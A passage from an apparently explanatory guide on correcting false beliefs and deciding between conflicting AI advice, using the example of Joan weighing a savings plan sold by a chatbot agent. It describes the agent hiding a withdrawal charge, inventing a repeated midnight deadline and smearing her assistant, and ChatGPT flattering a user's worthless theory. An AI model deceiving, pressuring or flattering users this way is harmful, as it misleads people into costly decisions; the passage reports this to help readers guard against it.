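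Marketing claims may also be harder to correct than health claims. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) reviewed 65 studies and found that the correlation between receiving a correction and believing the claim less was 0.18 for marketing and 0.27 for health. The correlation was 0.48 for misinformation that researchers had made up and 0.14 for real-world misinformation, so laboratory results probably overstate how well corrections work.

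Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that corrections of false science claims do work, and that a prominent review seemed to show otherwise because of how it combined two measures. Suppose a false story raises someone's belief from 30 to 70 out of 100, and a correction lowers it to 50. The correction has removed 20 points and left 20. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, even though the correction undid half the increase.

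In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) say they chose their review's measure because they wanted to know whether corrections eliminate false beliefs. They agree that corrections reduce false beliefs, by about 0.39 standard deviations. They also found signs that researchers leave unsuccessful corrections unpublished, so the true figure may be lower.

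### Replacing the false explanation

The practical lesson from the warehouse fire is to give the person another explanation. In a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) conclude that corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong. The format of the correction seems to matter much less. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) compared formats in four experiments and found that the choice had a limited effect (*Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*).

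The agent accused the assistant of criticising the plan in order to protect its provider, which gave Joan an explanation for their quarrel. If she only tells herself "that isn't proven", she still has no other explanation for the criticism and may return to the agent's. She can replace it with "the assistant criticised the plan because clause 4 contains a charge that the agent left out". Gemini gave Allan Brooks a similar alternative when it suggested that ChatGPT was mirroring his excitement, which explained why ChatGPT had praised a worthless theory.

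But an explanation can fill the gap even if it is false. The students couldn't check whether arson was the real cause, yet it still replaced the paint and gas as their explanation. A manipulative agent could use the same method to explain away a sound warning, so Joan should check the new explanation as carefully as the original claim.

People trying to help someone sometimes worry that a correction will backfire and strengthen the false belief. Van der Linden and colleagues describe this as fairly rare. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (2020) adds that repeating a myth while refuting it is safe in many circumstances. The only direct test it identifies of whether too many counterarguments backfire showed no such effect. A helper can therefore name the false claim and give several reasons against it. More caution makes sense if the person's chatbot has already predicted the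 criticism, because the average participant in these studies had not been prepared in that way.

### How long corrections last

The effect of a correction fades over time, mostly because people forget it. Van der Linden and colleagues cite one study in which a correction still had some effect after two years, but they note that few studies follow people for long. They suggest that repeating a correction may help.

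Much of the recent evidence comes from conversations with AI systems. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people about a conspiracy theory each person believed. The researchers reported that belief fell by about 20 per cent and that the effect remained two months later. *Science* has since attached Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* to the paper. According to that notice, the researchers told the journal that they had applied the screening criteria inconsistently in their paper and published analysis.

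The same three researchers have since found the immediate effect again. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans that removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. The AI still reduced belief when people knew it was meant to change their minds, when its replies were half as long, and when it sent a single tailored message instead of holding a conversation. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was told to persuade without facts or arguments. Most versions had fewer than 170 participants, enough to detect a halving of the effect but not a small loss. Still, the result is encouraging for a friend who has the facts but only one chance to send a message.

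The evidence that AI corrections last is weaker. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested AI conversations within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Belief in conspiracy theories fell about 7 points more, on a 100-point scale, than it did among people who discussed something unrelated.

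The follow-ups, one to two months later, covered other events. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump were less likely to think the truth about a second one would stay hidden, but those who had discussed Kirk were no less suspicious about a later attack on a church. Neither result shows whether the original correction lasted. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), conversations with an AI tutor at first corrected misconceptions better than a textbook, but after two months the two were close, and both still did better than no correction.

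One experiment is closer to Joan's problem because an AI system had created the false belief. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told participants that a model had misled them, then had another copy of the model rebut each false claim. Belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended up lower than before the first conversation. However, the misleading model had no chance to reply, as it might in a real dispute.

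### Going back over what the agent said

Joan can't correct a belief she has forgotten acquiring, so she scrolls through the agent's messages and lists the beliefs she got from them. Then she looks for other support for each one.

| What Joan took from the agent | Other support | What she does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan pays 5 per cent | The published terms | Keeps it |
| She can take some money out free of charge | Clause 9, but only after the first year | Keeps it, with the condition |
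| Most customers leave their money in for three years | None | Drops it and asks when she will need the money herself |
| Her assistant criticises rivals to protect its provider | The provider sells adverts, but nothing links them to this advice | Keeps the fact about adverts and drops the rest |
| The offer closes at midnight | None | Treats it as unknown until tomorrow |

The third item is the easiest to overlook because it sounds like harmless background. But it makes an early withdrawal seem unlikely, and Joan's decision depends on how likely that is.

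She does the same for her assistant, which once told her that all withdrawals were free. Next to each item she drops, she writes the reason and the clause number so she can reread the correction when she has forgotten it. Knowing about continued influence may also help a little. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who learned about the effect in detail beforehand relied less on outdated information but still relied on it to some extent.

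### The price of too much suspicion

If Joan decided that nothing a sales bot recommends can be any good and left her £8,000 where it is, she would give up about £400 a year in interest, twice the charge she was worried about.

Some of the protective measures described earlier had a similar drawback. Those that Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested also reduced belief in true information, and DISARM's flags reduced trust in AI assistants generally.

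Van der Linden and colleagues accept that any intervention may make people somewhat more sceptical of the news. They argue that some of the effect may come from the tests, because people who see mostly false headlines have good reason to start answering "false". They add that telling people which answers they got right can counteract the unwanted scepticism, and that a little more doubt about a true but sensational headline may be healthy. They also cite a meta-analysis in which inoculation improved people's ability to tell true from false. However, two of the statement's seven authors helped to develop inoculation videos and games, and the meta-analyses described earlier disagree on this point. A loss of belief in true claims therefore seems to be a real risk but not an inevitable one.

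Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that distrust can be appropriate even when a system meets every technical standard. They imagine a health insurer that uses AI to predict customers' illnesses and raise their premiums. Independent certification wouldn't remove the customers' reason for distrust, because the insurer would still profit from overestimating their risks. On this view, people can distrust a company's use of a system and still trust it with other tasks. Joan can let the agent find a clause for her without accepting its opinion of the plan.

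Paaßen and colleagues add that all distrust depends on trusting something else. For example, a doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis trusts her own experience. Joan can check her suspicion of the agent by identifying what she is trusting instead. If her doubt comes from clause 4, she is trusting a contract, but if she doubts the agent only because her assistant told her to, she has moved her trust from one chatbot to another.

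They also discuss the objections that distrust can keep people from using systems that would benefit them, and that many people lack the knowledge to distrust wisely or have no alternative to the system they distrust. The idea also doesn't specify how much distrust is enough for Joan, which depends on what she could gain or lose.

### Deciding by what is at stake

Sometimes the checks run out and neither system has been discredited. The user can still decide by comparing what she would gain from good advice with what she would lose from bad advice. Let G be the gain if the system is honest, L the loss if it isn't, and p the chance that it isn't. Following the advice pays on average if

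(1 − p) × G > p × L, which is the same as p < G / (G + L).

If the gain is 100 and the loss is 1,000, the limit is 100 / 1,100, or about 9 per cent. An honest mistake could cause as large a loss as manipulation, so p should include the chance of either.

Nobody can estimate p exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. In the invented example of mutual accusations, each system had a 50 per cent chance of being manipulative, or 21 per cent if honest systems often raise false alarms. Both figures are far above 9 per cent, so even without working out which system is lying, the user shouldn't take the risk on either one's word.

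She can also change the sum. Suppose that waiting a week costs 10 and would expose 80 per cent of bad offers. Alternatively, suppose she could risk a tenth of the money first, and that this would always reveal a bad offer before she committed the rest. Or suppose a human adviser charges 20, catches 90 per cent of bad offers and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good ones. These figures are invented too:

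| What she does | Average gain if the offer is good | Average loss if it is bad | Pays if the chance of a bad offer is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice at once | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Waits a week | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| Asks the adviser | 70 | 120 | 37% |
| Tries a tenth first | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The small trial helps so much only because she learns from it before investing more. If she put in a tenth and learned nothing, she would gain 10 or lose 100, and the limit would still be 9 per cent. But a trial can mislead her, since a fraudster may pay out on a small first investment to attract a larger one.

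With these figures, following the advice at once is better on average than paying the adviser if the chance of a bad offer is below about 3 per cent. But averages are a poor guide when the user couldn't recover from the loss. Someone who would lose her home if things went wrong should follow the advice at once only if the chance of a bad offer is much lower than that.

Doing nothing can also be risky. If one chatbot tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance and another tells him to rest, he should call the ambulance even if he thinks the second chatbot is probably right, because wrongly resting would be worse than wrongly calling.

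### When to stop asking chatbots

More questions to AI systems are unlikely to help when:

- the answers keep changing but no new document or fact has come up
- the user is asking for reassurance, as Brooks did more than 50 times
- the missing fact is one that only a person or an organisation can supply
- a system urges her to keep the matter secret or to act before she talks to anyone
- a wrong answer could cost her something she can't get back, such as her health, her home or a legal right.

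The right person to ask depends on the decision. For a choice about savings, a free money-guidance service may be enough. For a pension or a large investment, a regulated adviser who charges a fee is usually a better choice than one who earns commission, and the user should check that the adviser is on the regulator's register. Questions about medicines should go to a pharmacist or doctor, and questions about a court deadline to a lawyer or legal advice charity. Someone who has already sent money or given away a password should immediately call her bank on the number printed on her card, not on a number that either chatbot gives her.

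People make mistakes and have interests too, so she should ask how the adviser earns money. She should also bring the original documents, because an adviser who sees only a chatbot's summary may repeat its mistakes.

### What Joan does

Joan has read the terms and checked the bank, so she can work out what the plan pays without relying on the agent. She still doesn't know whether she will need the money early. Compared with the account at 3.5 per cent, the plan earns £360 more if she keeps it for three years, but £77 less if she closes it after one. If those were the only two possibilities, the plan would be better on average unless she was more than 82 per cent likely to close it after one year (360 / (360 + 77)). She had guessed 40 per cent. The agent left out an important charge, but the plan it was selling seems decent.

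She still doesn't have to buy it before midnight. She finds a three-year plan from another bank on a comparison site. It pays 4.8 per cent and has a similar withdrawal charge. If the deadline is real and she misses it, she can take that plan instead and earn £16 a year less, or £48 less over three years. Waiting until morning costs her about £1 in interest, so she closes all the chat windows and goes to bed.

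In the morning, the supermarket's plan is still available at 5 per cent, and the agent tells her the offer closes at midnight tonight. The supermarket might have extended the offer by a day, but a second identical deadline makes that hard to believe.

Joan phones a free money-guidance service. The woman who answers can't recommend a particular plan, but she asks what the money is for, which neither AI system had asked. Joan says most of it is for later, but her boiler is old and she may need £3,000 for a new one next winter. After the call, she decides to put £3,000 in the account at 3.5 per cent, where she can withdraw it without a charge. She will earn £45 a year less in interest than if she put everything in the plan.

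Joan can leave the other £5,000 untouched for three years. The supermarket's plan would pay £10 a year more on it than the other bank's, and she has now read every clause of the plan's terms. She opens it using the ordinary form on the website, without the agent. Then she sends the supermarket a complaint with screenshots of both deadlines.

She keeps her assistant but decides to check who advertises with its provider before she follows any bank recommendation. She still doesn't know whether anyone told the agent to leave out the withdrawal charge.
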